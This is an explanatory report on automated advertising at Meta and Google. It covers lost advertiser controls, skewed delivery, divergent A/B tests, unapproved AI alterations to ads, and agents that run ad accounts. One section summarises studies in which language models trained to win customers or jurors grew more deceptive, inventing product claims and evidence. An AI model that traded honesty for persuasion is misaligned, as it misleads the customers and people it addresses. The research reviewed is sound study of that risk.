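Over the past two years, Meta has mostly removed advertisers' controls or changed the default settings. On 21 January 2025 it withdrew detailed targeting exclusions, which had let advertisers leave out people with particular interests or characteristics. Rijo reports that Meta justified this by citing 22% better performance without them. Meta also dropped the cap on the share of a campaign's budget that could be spent on existing customers. Advertisers can partly replace the cap by putting existing customers in a separate ad set with its own daily spending limit, according to Meta's instructions to developers.

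Defaults affect more advertisers than the removal of options does, because many people never open the settings. Meta (2025) told developers that automatic placements are the default. By April 2026, Advantage+ was also on by default for campaigns aimed at sales, leads or app downloads, according to EMARKETER's *Meta expands AI business assistant to all advertisers*.

Hayley Owen, a media director at the agency Deutsch, told Marketing Brew that her team has to "play Whac-A-Mole" to find features that Meta has switched on without telling them. Meta responded to part of this complaint in March 2026. If an advertiser opts out of Advantage+ creative, which alters the ad itself, Meta now saves that choice for future campaigns instead of opting them in again.

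A saved preference applies only to the features listed in it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta will turn on product browsing in existing ads on October 28* that Meta planned to add a feature to ads already running. With this feature, tapping an ad may open a product page inside Facebook or Instagram. Advertisers could opt out, but those who missed the notice would be running a different ad from the one they had approved.

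By contrast, Google has given advertisers more control over Performance Max, which they had long criticised as a "black box". PPC Land, the trade news site Rijo founded, reports that Google did not add controls over brand-name searches until 2023, after retailers had spent millions bidding on their own trademarks. Google also used to favour Performance Max automatically when an account ran it alongside a Standard Shopping campaign for the same products. *New Performance Max features*, by Naresh, Shah and Durany, announced that Ad Rank would determine which campaign ran instead. This gave manually managed shopping campaigns a fairer chance of running.

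In August 2025, Google's *Unlock more visibility and control in Performance Max* (2025) described further additions, including lists of search terms to avoid and more demographic targeting. In January 2026 Google added a single list of blocked sites and apps for the whole account, and in April it let advertisers exclude their own customer lists. By July some advertisers could switch off the Display Network and search partners (outside sites that carry Google's search ads).

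Google has also made it easier for advertisers to see where their money went. *About the channel performance report for Performance Max* describes a page that shows how each channel contributes to a campaign's conversion goals. However, the report helps only after the ads have run, and Google can still add channels without being asked. When Google introduced ads on the navigation app Waze for American store campaigns, its *Access new inventory and channel performance reporting in Performance Max campaigns* stated that "no additional setup is required", so an advertiser who did not want to appear on Waze would first have had to notice the change.

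The newest control, a slider for each channel, lets the advertiser influence the channel mix directly. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Channel Settings Prioritization Slider (Alpha Test)* (2026) reported on 26 August that Google was testing it. If the shop's target is $20 per conversion, moving the YouTube slider up lets the system pay more than that for a conversion there, and moving it down makes the system stricter. The slider doesn't fix YouTube's share of the budget. Georgia Bloomberg, in *Google Ads Is Testing PMax Channel Controls. Should Advertisers Use Them?*, notes that Google had not publicly confirmed the test, so few advertisers should plan around it.

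Changes to bidding can also move money between channels. Search Engine Roundtable quotes a warning from Google that its August 2026 bidding change for budget-limited campaigns could shift how Performance Max distributes traffic.

### Meta's aim of full automation by the end of 2026

In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta wanted to automate the whole advertising process by the end of 2026. According to Campaign Asia's summary of the report, *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026*, a business would submit a product image or web address and a budget. Meta's AI would then produce the pictures, video and text, choose the audience, recommend how much to spend and decide between Facebook and Instagram. People would see different versions of the same ad depending on, for example, where they were.

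By autumn 2026, automated choice of audience, placement and budget was the standard setting for the main types of campaign, and advertisers could use Meta's tools to generate images and text. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*, reported a further release of creative, testing and text tools in June. Hale (2026), in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*, described a platform that would need only context and guidance from advertisers.

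Part of that suite had not been released by June. advertising.gr's *Meta* reported that the new creative platform, which would learn from a brand's earlier ads, was due in the following months. In October, Meta announced product browsing for the existing system, along with new terms. *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these terms make advertisers solely responsible for Meta's AI edits. Late in the year, Meta had arguably automated delivery for most advertisers who accepted the defaults, while its creative tools were available but incomplete. Media buyers who spoke to Marketing Brew expected full automation to take much longer than the reported deadline.

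### Adoption and performance

Meta's end-to-end AI campaigns reached an annual run rate of $60 billion in 2025, according to a Meta figure reported by EMARKETER. A run rate scales a recent pace of spending up to a full year, so this isn't the total for 2025.

Search Engine Journal's *Why Your AI Ad Strategy Is Only As Good As Your Data* reports that more than a million advertisers use Performance Max, that Advantage+ accounts for 35% of American retail ad spending on Meta, and that TikTok's equivalent, Smart+, rose from 9% to 42% of performance campaigns in a year. The article does not explain who measured these figures or how. They also count different things (advertisers, money and campaigns), so they can't show which product is ahead. Because Advantage+ is the default on Meta, its share includes spending by advertisers who never looked at the setting as well as by those who tested it and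 chose it.

The platforms argue mainly that automation gets better results. When Meta launched Advantage+ shopping campaigns in August 2022, it reported a 12% lower cost per purchase across 15 A/B tests, which compare two versions of a campaign on separate groups of people. For product browsing, it cited 3% more conversions in a test of 117,700 advertisers. Google cites a study it commissioned from the data company TransUnion. The study used 125 statistical models of advertising by American retailers and electronics companies, and its data end in 2023, before Google added most of the controls described above.

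Meta's engineers wrote in 2024 that advertisers new to Advantage+ creative saw a 22% increase in return on ad spend when they turned on its "AI-driven targeting features". Others have repeated the figure less precisely. Campaign Asia applies it to advertisers using AI tools in general, and Search Engine Journal applies it to those adopting creative features. In its short description, Meta does not say whether it compared these advertisers with similar ones who left the features off. Without such a comparison, some of the increase could come from the season or from other improvements the advertisers made.

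A lower cost per purchase does not prove that the ads caused more purchases. The system may have become better at finding people who were about to buy anyway. An advertiser can check this with a holdout, in which the platform withholds the ads from a random group and compares sales. Practical Ecommerce's *3 Performance Max Updates for 2026* describes a comparable Google experiment that measures what Performance Max adds to an account's other campaigns.

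Agencies' experience is mixed. Jeremy Schulkin of Hawke Media told Marketing Brew that Advantage+ accounts for 60% to 70% of his agency's spending on Meta, but he complained of overspending on "lower quality placements" and on audiences and regions that showed little interest. Daniel Johnson, of the agency We Scale Startups, has seen gains from automated targeting and budgeting but treats Meta's numbers as a rough guide. These are individual accounts from people who make a living by managing campaigns, though an agency that puts most of its Meta budget into Advantage+ has little reason to invent faults in it.

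### Delivery that skews by sex or race

In 2019, Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook ads reach a fairly even mix of people when the advertiser leaves the audience open. They spent more than $8,500 on dozens of campaigns, changed one feature at a time, and recorded who saw each ad.

In one experiment, the budget alone changed the share of men among the people an ad reached. The same ad ran to the same target audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people reached with the smallest budgets and less than 45% with the largest. This is probably because other advertisers compete harder for women's attention, so an ad with a low budget loses more of the auctions to reach women.

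The content of the ad mattered much more. With identical targeting and budgets, the audience for a bodybuilding ad was over 75% men, and the audience for a cosmetics ad was over 90% women. The researchers then tested different combinations of the text, headline and image, and found that the image produced most of the skew. When they swapped the two images while the ads were running, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

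That speed suggested that Facebook was classifying the pictures itself, without waiting for people to react. To test this, Ali and colleagues made pictures about 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but the image data stayed in the file. Across all US users, ads with stereotypically masculine pictures reached an audience that was 58% men, compared with 44% for the feminine pictures. The invisible versions reached the same mix of people as the visible ones. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so the difference had to come from the platform's automated predictions.

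Ali and colleagues also ran ads for eleven kinds of job, each with five different images. Facebook does not report the race of an ad's audience, so they used North Carolina voter records to build a target audience in which the white voters lived in some regions and the Black voters in others. Facebook's reports by region then showed the approximate racial mix of the people each ad reached. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% men and over 70% white. For janitor jobs, the audience was over 65% women and over 75% Black. Audiences for housing ads ranged from 51% to over 72% Black. All the job ads ran at the same time, with the same target audience and bidding strategy, so they faced the same competition, and the differences in who saw them must have come from the ads' content.

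The researchers had asked Facebook to find people who would click, and it may have predicted those clicks correctly, but a correct prediction can still keep a job ad away from most of the women who would have applied. The results come from one set of ads on a system Meta has since rebuilt, so the percentages don't apply to Advantage+. However, Advantage+ also chooses people by predicted response, and it encourages advertisers to leave the audience open. In the study, opening the transparent-picture test to all US users increased the skew, perhaps because the system had more people to choose from.

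Restricting the advertiser's choices does not solve this problem. In 2019 Facebook settled several lawsuits by no longer letting advertisers target housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code, but the skew in the study arose without such targeting.

In a June 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System for delivering housing ads. The system compares the sex and estimated race of the people who saw an ad with those of everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to narrow the gap. Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system from outside Meta in 2025 and found that it reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a housing ad reached fewer people for the same budget.

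### A/B tests that compare different audiences

The same selection affects the tests that advertisers use to choose between ads. Suppose the shoe shop tests a "comfort" ad against a "style" ad. Meta randomly decides which of the two each person is eligible to see, but its delivery system then picks the most promising people within each group. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, examine this effect, known as divergent delivery. It can make the worse ad look better:

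| | Comfort ad | Style ad |
|---|---|---|
| Regular customers reached | 200, of whom 10% buy | 800, of whom 8% buy |
| Newcomers reached | 800, of whom 2% buy | 200, of whom 1% buy |
| Total sales per 1,000 people | 36 | 66 |

In this invented example, the comfort ad does better with both groups, but the style ad appears to win easily because the system showed it mostly to regular customers. The shop sees only the totals, perhaps divided by age and sex, and can't correct for the difference in audiences because it doesn't know which characteristics the system used.

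Braun and Schwartz observed divergent delivery in a real campaign. In the summer of 2018, they helped the City of Detroit test 14 ads, most of them recruiting for public jobs, on Facebook and Instagram users aged 18 to 40. The ads reached 96,150 people, of whom 50.2% were women. Women made up 52.2% of the audience for ads about domestic violence officers, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4% for patrol officer ads with a man in the foreground. These gaps are small, but sex is one of the few characteristics that Facebook reports. The researchers worry mainly about traits that advertisers cannot see, which could differ more.

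*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) compares the audiences of competing ads in 181,890 A/B tests. Four of its five authors work for Meta, and the team had access to the 72 numbers that Meta's ad-ranking system uses to summarise each user. They compared the audiences on these and other characteristics. If only chance separated the audiences, about 5% of the comparisons would be statistically significant, but 25% were. In 22% of comparisons, the difference was both statistically significant and larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a difference that matters.

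They found no such imbalance in 3,204 holdout tests, which Meta calls Lift tests. In these tests, Meta puts both groups through the same selection, then withholds the ad from one group at the last moment. This gives a sound estimate of an ad's effect on the people it reached. It can't show which of two ads has the better content, because each ad's estimate applies to a different audience.

Burtch and colleagues argue that divergent delivery is intentional and often useful. A shop that only wants to know which ad will sell more boots on Meta should want the test to include Meta's choice of audience, since a real campaign will include it too. But the result can mislead the shop if it treats "style beats comfort" as a fact about its customers and changes its window display to match. The American Marketing Association (2025), summarising Braun and Schwartz, similarly accepts the tests but objects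 to presenting their results as if they came from balanced experiments. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* that academics make this mistake too.

Careful settings can reduce differences between the audiences a platform picks for each ad. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of how comments affect people's response to a post, split its budget evenly among its ads, launched them all at once and tried to show each person only one. It also set the platform to reach as many people as possible instead of seeking engagement, which should have made the system less likely to pick different kinds of people for each ad.

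Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in tests that met their strictest criteria, under which the competing ads had identical objectives, targeting, budgets, bidding and placement. Only three of the 181,890 tests met those criteria, and a search of two years of tests found 17 more. In their own demonstration, they also set the placement by hand, limiting the ads to the Facebook news feed. Restricting placement this way in an Advantage+ campaign switches off its Advantage+ status, so the cleanest test of an ad's content takes place outside the automated system that will later deliver it.

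## Ad text and images made by AI

AI tools now produce text and images for many of the ads that these delivery systems choose between. An advertiser's control over the content depends largely on whether a person reviews the whole ad before customers see it, only its separate parts, or only the material that the platform starts from.

### What the advertiser approves

Suppose the shoe shop asks an AI tool for a boots ad. The tool drafts a headline, a description and a picture. Someone at the shop corrects them, and the platform runs the result unchanged. That person has approved a finished ad, as they would with an agency's work. They may overlook a false claim, but they have seen exactly what the shop is publishing.

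The shop can instead approve a set of parts for the platform to combine. If it supplies 10 headlines, 4 descriptions and 5 pictures, and each ad uses two headlines in order, one description and one picture, there are 10 × 9 × 4 × 5 = 1,800 possible ads. Someone can check the 19 parts in a few minutes, but nobody will check all 1,800 ads. Most combinations are harmless because a person approved every sentence in them, but a few may mislead even though each part is accurate. For example, "Now £60" could be true of the sandals but appear above a picture of £140 boots.

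The platform can also write text at the moment it shows the ad. Google has been testing this in AI Mode, the part of its search engine that answers questions in conversation. In May 2026 it announced two ad formats, both being tested in the United States, that include an explainer written by its Gemini model. According to Marketing Brew, the explainer may compare the advertised product with information from the unpaid search results.

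The shop can't read these explainers in advance because they don't exist until someone searches. The wording can depend on the question and on what else Google finds, and a language model may answer the same question differently each time. A preview would show only a sample. If one version in 500 contained a false claim, a shop that previewed 20 versions would have about a 4% chance of seeing the error. If the platform then wrote 20,000 versions, about 40 would contain a false claim. The shop could look for those afterwards only if the platform kept every version and shared it.

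Google's AI Max combines these arrangements. The advertiser writes and approves some headlines, and the text feature adds others based on those headlines and the advertiser's website. Meta's Advantage+ creative tools do something similar with pictures, producing altered versions of a photograph the advertiser uploaded.

### Opt-outs, excluded words and brand guidance

In AI Max, advertisers can turn off text generation while keeping the other features, list words that generated text must not contain, and describe messages it should avoid. A word list is easy to enforce but narrow. If the shop's boots leak, it can exclude "waterproof", but the system could still write that they keep your feet dry in a downpour. An instruction not to suggest that the boots resist water covers both phrases, but the shop has to rely on a model to interpret it correctly. The announcement that Marketing Brew covered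 mentioned no way for advertisers to edit or approve the wording of the AI Mode explainers.

Meta introduced a similar list of restricted words for generated text in August 2025. PPC Land (2026) found no documented equivalent for images that would let an advertiser prevent changes to the product or the model's face. Since July 2025, advertisers have been able to compare how AI-made versions of an image performed against the original. The results are available only after customers have seen both, and a distorted image could rank first because the comparison measures performance.

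Meta's creative tool, launched in June 2026 and at first limited to selected advertisers, also takes guidance from the brand. It uses the brand's earlier ads and posts as examples of its identity and tone, as Hutchinson reported. This should make the results look more like the brand's own work, but they can still be inaccurate. For example, an image can match a bicycle company's style and still show a bicycle that nobody could ride.

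Opting out is the strongest control where it works. In Marketing Brew's *Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026), Meta spokesperson Simone Levien said that advertisers can leave AI creative testing at any time in their account settings. Meta runs these tests of AI-made versions on what Levien called a small share of ad impressions.

Advertisers describe a more laborious process. In *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers* (Parisi, 2026), Brie Read, founder of the British tights brand Snag, said she had to decline each feature separately every time she posted something. That was in February, a month before Meta began saving some of these choices. Meghan Kelly, who runs the agency Formada Social, wrote that features her team had disabled came back on.

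Other agencies have described the same fault. EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers* reports that advertisers encountered bugs that turned on features Meta leaves off by default, and one executive said this had affected most of their 15 clients on Meta. SBS News' *제품·모델 멋대로 바꾸는 메타 AI 광고 도구…광고주들 "황당"* notes that an agency may run hundreds or thousands of ads at once. Checking every setting before each launch therefore takes a lot of work, and because an opt-out can reverse without notice, agencies also have to check it again after the launch.

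### A bicycle with two handlebars

In June 2026 the American outdoor retailer REI ran an Instagram ad for a bicycle made by the French brand Van Rysel. The bicycle in the ad had a second set of handlebars sticking out of the saddle, illegible lettering on the frame and disc brakes on the wrong side of the wheel, and it was missing a crank arm.

Van Rysel had hired the fitness model Amity Rockwell for a photo shoot and supplied a real photograph to REI. REI said Meta had automatically enrolled it in an "AI personalization tool", which altered the picture after REI uploaded it. According to PPC Land's timeline, the ad ran from about 15 June until 22 June, when REI removed it after a public backlash and an article in *Fast Company*. REI then left the programme.

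A person had presumably approved the original photograph, but nobody at REI appears to have approved the altered version, and nobody there acted on it for about a week. The alteration changed Rockwell's face as well as the bicycle, so it affected a model and a manufacturer who had no access to REI's settings.

On 13 July, Business Insider published interviews with eight advertisers and agency executives. All eight said that correcting mistakes made by Meta's AI had become routine, according to The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*. The marketer Abigail Hogue had photographed a Valentine's Day campaign herself, and Meta's tools garbled its text and warped the products. Friends accused her of posting "AI slop". She asked for a refund, which she said had still not arrived weeks later.

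Some of the other examples are less serious than they first appear. Meta's tools turned a pyjama dress into a shirt and trousers, and put men into an ad for a women's networking group. SBS News reports that the tools changed the pyjamas without asking the advertiser, but EMARKETER and The Next Web report that they recommended the change to the ads consultant Jessica Gleim. If Gleim saw the picture and rejected it, the approval step worked and she lost only time, whereas REI's ad reached the public without any such step.

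Snag's case is closer to REI's. Read showed Parisi altered ads, including one of a woman with three legs. Other versions made larger models thinner or replaced Black models with white women, which undermined a brand known for inclusive casting. Read said Meta was altering 5% of an advertiser's ads even after she had opted out of everything she could. The figure is her own but fits Levien's "small share". Meta turned the testing off for Snag after Read complained publicly.

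It is hard to tell how often this happens. Eight people who agreed to discuss their problems with a journalist don't represent Meta's millions of advertisers. Ashley Banks of Iced Media, an agency that is an official partner of Meta, told Parisi she had not seen other AI-made ads run without the advertiser's consent. She did confirm that Meta and TikTok turn many AI features on automatically, and that advertisers have to find "a lot of tiny menus" to turn them off. Even Gleim still rates Meta as the best platform because of its data, according to AdExchanger's *Meta’s Slop Problem; What’s A Media Buyer To Do?*

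When Business Insider asked about the errors, Meta pointed to its terms, which make it "the advertiser's responsibility to review the AI outputs". Thubron reports in *REI pulls AI-generated bike ad* that the terms for Meta's generative ad tools also warn that outputs may be "inaccurate, incomplete, misleading, offensive, and/or inappropriate".

The review clause is reasonable when Meta shows an advertiser a picture and asks them to accept it. It makes much less sense when Meta creates a new version after approval, using a feature the advertiser doesn't know is on. REI could have reviewed its settings, but it had no reason to review an output it hadn't requested. The clause settles who is responsible between Meta and the advertiser, but it doesn't give the advertiser a way to do the review.

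Errors in ad text can cost advertisers money directly. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts*, reported in November that Meta's AI tools had posted discount offers even where advertisers had turned promotions off. Customers can't spot a mistaken 20% discount the way they can spot a bicycle with too many handlebars, so they are likely to expect the discount at the checkout.

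### Effects on clicks, sales and reputation

The best experimental evidence on AI-made ads comes from ads that people and AI agents made together. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 Americans to work with either another person or an AI agent. Each team had 40 minutes to make ads for a think tank's annual report. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could chat, edit text, choose stock photographs and generate pictures with DALL-E 3. It could do everything its human partner could except submit an ad, so a person approved every finished ad.

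People working with an agent each submitted 50% more ads than people working in human pairs, or about 5.8 compared with 3.8, calculated from the totals. A human pair still produced more ads than one person with an agent, nearly eight compared with about six. Ju and Aral didn't test people working alone, so the experiment can't show how much the agent added to one person's output.

A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on a seven-point scale. The human-AI teams' ads scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 lower for images, and the raters said they were about equally likely to click on either group's ads. The human-AI teams' text was also more uniform. When Ju and Aral converted each ad's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, the human-AI ads lay closer to their group's average than the other ads did to theirs. That could be a disadvantage on Meta, which advises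 advertisers to vary their ads.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X in January and February 2025. They put five ads in each of 400 campaigns and gave every campaign its own set of ZIP codes, so the campaigns would not compete for the same people. The ads received 4.9 million impressions and 7,546 clicks.

| Outcome on X | Human-AI ads compared with human-human ads | Statistically significant? |
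|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate (average 0.14%) | About 1% lower, in relative terms | No |
| Cost per click (average $7.53) | $0.12 higher | No |
| Time spent reading the report | No measurable difference | No |

The estimate for clicks rules out a large effect, since its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6% fewer clicks to 4% more. Better text did help, as each additional point for text quality went with about 3.5% more clicks and 5.5% more reading time. But the agents raised text quality by only a third of a point, which would increase clicks by about 1%. The weaker images may have raised the cost per click slightly, although that result was not statistically significant either.

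The image result is also the most likely to be out of date, because the participants used image tools from 2024. X's system chose who saw each ad, so divergent delivery may affect all of the results.

Ju and Aral measured clicks, costs and reading time. The ads promoted a report, so there were no purchases to count, and they did not ask whether the ads changed anyone's opinion of the think tank. Clicks can be a poor guide to sales. Suppose an accurate ad brings the shoe shop 1,000 clicks and 30 sales. A more exciting ad that exaggerates the boots' quality might bring 1,100 clicks and 35 sales, but if customers later return 10 of those purchases, the shop is left with only 25 sales.

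The evidence on reputation is mostly individual cases. A Reddit post accusing REI of using "AI slop" received nearly 960 upvotes, and Read said that Snag's customers "genuinely hate" the altered ads. Neither shows how many people stopped buying. The clearest commercial effect so far may be on Meta, because Snag considered moving some of its advertising elsewhere.

### Moloch's Bargain

Ads could also exaggerate because of how developers train the models that write them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether a model trained to win over customers would start to mislead them. Writers on this subject use the name Moloch for competition in which everyone does worse by trying to win.

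El and Zou gave two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, descriptions of electronics sold on Amazon and instructed them to write a persuasive paragraph "while staying true to the provided description". For each of 1,024 products, a model wrote two pitches. Then 20 customers simulated by GPT-4o mini compared the pitches, commented on them and chose one to buy.

The simpler of two training methods, rejection fine-tuning, keeps the pitch that most customers preferred and discards the other. Training then makes the model more likely to produce pitches like the winner. Let a be the product description, m the winning pitch with the reasoning that led to it, and π the probability that the model assigns to a text. Training minimises the average of:

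L₁ = −log π(m | a)

The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each customer said about both pitches. If tᵢ is the comment from customer i, training minimises the average of:

L₂ = L₁ − Σ log π(tᵢ | a, both pitches)

where the sum covers all 20 customers. Neither formula contains anything about truth. A false claim that attracts customers counts exactly as much as a true one.

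El and Zou tested the trained models on another 1,024 products. Simulated customers chose between the trained model's pitch and the original model's, so a 50% win rate would mean no improvement. GPT-4o then judged which pitches were deceptive.

| Model and training | Contests won | Deceptive pitches before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
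| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

In one example, neither the original description of a Garmin watch case nor the untrained model's pitch mentioned the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch referred to "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described the case as soft, flexible silicone.

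The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's sales by 6.3 points and deception by 5.7%. Text feedback raised sales by 5.9 points and deception by 14.0%. A "sale" here means that a customer who had to choose between two pitches for the same product chose the model's pitch.

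The 14% is a relative increase. Deceptive pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of all pitches. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times on each set of pitches. Two of the three runs gave 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the other run in each set. Qwen's relative increases were larger, but its sales hardly rose, so its results don't show that it traded honesty for sales.

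Stronger evidence comes from a second set of customers, whom El and Zou described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. After training with text feedback from these customers, Llama won 57.1% of contests, and the share of its pitches that were deceptive rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. All three checks after training gave higher figures than any check before it. Across both sets of customers, both models and both methods, deception in sales pitches rose in all eight comparisons. Some of the increases were tiny, so the evidence is more convincing on the direction of the effect than on its size.

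Unlike real customers, the simulated ones saw only the text, so they could not look up the watch case, read a review or return the watch. El and Zou note that real users might penalise invented claims. Some of the simulated customers in the main experiment had unusual biographies, such as those of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

To check the simulation, El and Zou showed real people pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the pitch from the text-feedback version of Llama in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This suggests the simulated customers' taste in pitches was realistic, but it doesn't show that people would have bought the products or been satisfied with them. The analysis also overstates how certain the result is, because it treats all 925 choices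 as independent although only 38 people made them.

Later work on related tasks found much larger effects. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each model received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model. It was rewarded mainly for raising the juror's estimated probability of convicting. With a sceptical juror, training the smaller of the two main models increased the average rise in that probability from 0.49 to 0.86. Its invented claims increased from about one per trial to more than six.

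Wei and colleagues also tested the models on a task closer to advertising than the courtroom one, persuading a buyer to view a house. The models had not trained on this task, but they invented more claims there too. This experiment shares a weakness with El and Zou's because the juror was simulated, and the model that played the juror also identified the invented claims. *Used Car Salesbots* (2026) reports a similar pattern in bargaining, where agents trained only to get a good deal became more deceptive.

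Wei and colleagues found that honest methods such as logical argument also went with larger changes in belief. The reward did not depend on whether the persuasion was honest. The researchers got the best balance by telling the model which methods were acceptable, training it on some honest examples and deducting reward for dishonest methods. Making the model better at recognising invented claims did not reliably make it more honest.

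None of these experiments tested Google's or Meta's ad-writing systems, and advertisers can't see what rewards those companies use in training. The results matter most where a platform both writes new text and learns from customers' responses. A platform that only chooses between headlines a person has approved can still favour the most misleading one, but it can't make up new details such as the silicone case.

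## Agents that operate advertising accounts

An agent with access to a whole advertising account may be able to both rewrite headlines and raise budgets, whereas automated bidding can't change headlines and a headline-writing tool can't change budgets. The agent takes an instruction in ordinary language and works out which settings to change, so one sentence could lead it to pause an ad, or to build or delete a campaign.

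Some of these agents, such as Google's Ads Advisor, belong to the ad platform. Others, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, are general assistants that reach the account through a connector. The platforms' official connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024 and later donated to the Linux Foundation, according to PPC Land (2026).

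### How an agent carries out a request

A language model produces text, so it needs a connector to change an ad account. The connector is a server that gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and fields to fill in. To raise a budget, the model writes a request with the tool, the campaign and the new amount. The server sends this to the ad platform as a command and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step.

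Google describes this loop for a simple question, "How is my campaign performance this week?" The model looks through its tools and picks the search tool, the server queries the account, and the results go into the model's context, which is the text it can take into account at one time. The model then writes an answer. A request to change something takes more steps:

1. Read the instruction and settle what it means.
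2. Query the account for the relevant figures.
3. Plan the changes.
4. Call the tools that make them.
5. Query the account again to check the result.

The agent may repeat this loop several times. For example, a user can ask X's connector in one sentence for a new campaign. The agent then looks up the account and payment source, creates the campaign, adds a "line item" (X's name for an ad group) and sets the targeting. Each call uses what the previous one returned, so if the agent picks the wrong account at the start, it will build everything in that account.

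### One request with several meanings

Suppose the shoe shop tells an agent: "Pause ads below a 0.3% click rate and raise bids on the best three." The agent queries the account and gets these figures for the past week:

| Ad | Showings | Clicks | Click rate | Ad cost | Sales | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots video | 50,000 | 450 | 0.90% | $400 | $1,200 | 3.0 |
| Boots photo | 40,000 | 240 | 0.60% | $250 | $1,250 | 5.0 |
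| Sandals offer | 30,000 | 240 | 0.80% | $200 | $300 | 1.5 |
| Trainers | 20,000 | 100 | 0.50% | $100 | $450 | 4.5 |
| Work boots | 20,000 | 50 | 0.25% | $80 | $560 | 7.0 |
| Winter boots (new) | 400 | 1 | 0.25% | $3 | $0 | 0 |

The first half of the instruction sets an exact-sounding threshold, and two ads fall below it. The winter boots ad has had only 400 showings, which is far too few to judge it. An ad with a true click rate of 0.5% would get one click or none from 400 showings about 40% of the time. The work boots ad has had enough showings, and its click rate is low, but the people who do click tend to buy, and it earns more per dollar than anything else in the account. An agent that follows the instruction literally will switch that ad off.

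"Click rate" is also ambiguous, because Meta reports one rate that counts every click on an ad and another that counts only clicks on its link. If only 140 of the boots video's 450 clicks were on the link, its link click rate would be 0.28%, and an agent using that rate would pause that ad as well.

The second half leaves the agent more to decide, because "best" could refer to click rate, sales or return. By click rate, the best three ads are the boots video, the sandals offer and the boots photo. By sales, they are the boots photo, the boots video and the work boots. By return, they are the work boots, the boots photo and the trainers. Only the boots photo is in the top three on every measure. If the agent ranks by sales or return, it also has to decide what to do about the work boots ad, which it has just paused and is now supposed to promote.

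The shop also hasn't said how much to raise the bids, and an ad may not have its own bid. On X, the bid belongs to the line item, which can hold several ads. If the best three ads share a line item and the agent raises the bid by 15% for each of them, the bid rises by 52% in total. Under automated bidding, the agent would have to change the target instead or ask the shop what to do.

An agent can carry out a clear instruction wrongly if its data is out of date. Suppose the agent reads a bid of $2.00 at 9:00 and plans to raise it by 15% to $2.30. At 9:05 a colleague cuts the bid to $1.50 because stock is running low. At 9:10 the agent sets the bid to $2.30, which undoes the colleague's cut and raises the current bid by 53%. This would be less likely if the agent read the bid again just before changing it. The week's sales figures are also incomplete because some conversions come in late.

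The agent's final check won't catch most of these problems. It will confirm that two ads are paused and three bids are higher, as planned. That would reveal a failed command but not a misreading of "best", because the check would find the planned changes either way.

A more detailed instruction avoids some of these problems. The shop could tell the agent to find ads with at least 5,000 showings in the last 14 days, a link click rate below 0.3% and a return below 4, and to list them before changing anything. An ad with a true click rate of 0.5% would fall below the 0.3% cutoff only about 1% of the time over 5,000 showings. Nico (2026), in *How to Set Up the Meta Ads MCP in 3 Steps*, similarly advises users to include a date range, a specific metric and a threshold in every request.

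### Platform assistants and outside agents

In April 2026, Google promised that Ads Advisor would ask for approval before acting. Google controls both that agent and the screen where the request appears. The promise names Ads Advisor, so an advertiser who uses another Google assistant, such as Ask Advisor, would need to check separately whether it asks too. Google's connector gives less assurance because, although its newest tools preview each change before making it, Google doesn't control the outside agent that reads the preview.

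Meta's business assistant works inside Ads Manager, where advertisers run their campaigns, and mostly gives advice. According to Meta's training material, it makes recommendations, answers questions about performance, compares an advertiser with similar businesses and offers fixes for common account problems. Meta told advertisers that the assistant works better together with Meta's connectors, which are meant for work done through outside tools, such as reports that cover several platforms. Amazon also offers both an assistant, Ads Agent, and an MCP server. The server entered closed beta in November 2025 and supports Claude and ChatGPT.

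An outside agent can compare Meta's results with Google's, which Meta has little reason to let its own assistant do. An outside agent can also act against the platform's recommendations. When Meta launched its connectors, an advertiser asked on LinkedIn whether Claude could turn off Meta's AI enhancements for clients. According to PPC Land, Brody K., who works for Meta, replied that it should be able to, but advised testing the enhancements first because "you may be less competitive in the auction". For the agencies that complained of settings switching back on by themselves, checking those settings daily may be one of the better uses of an agent.

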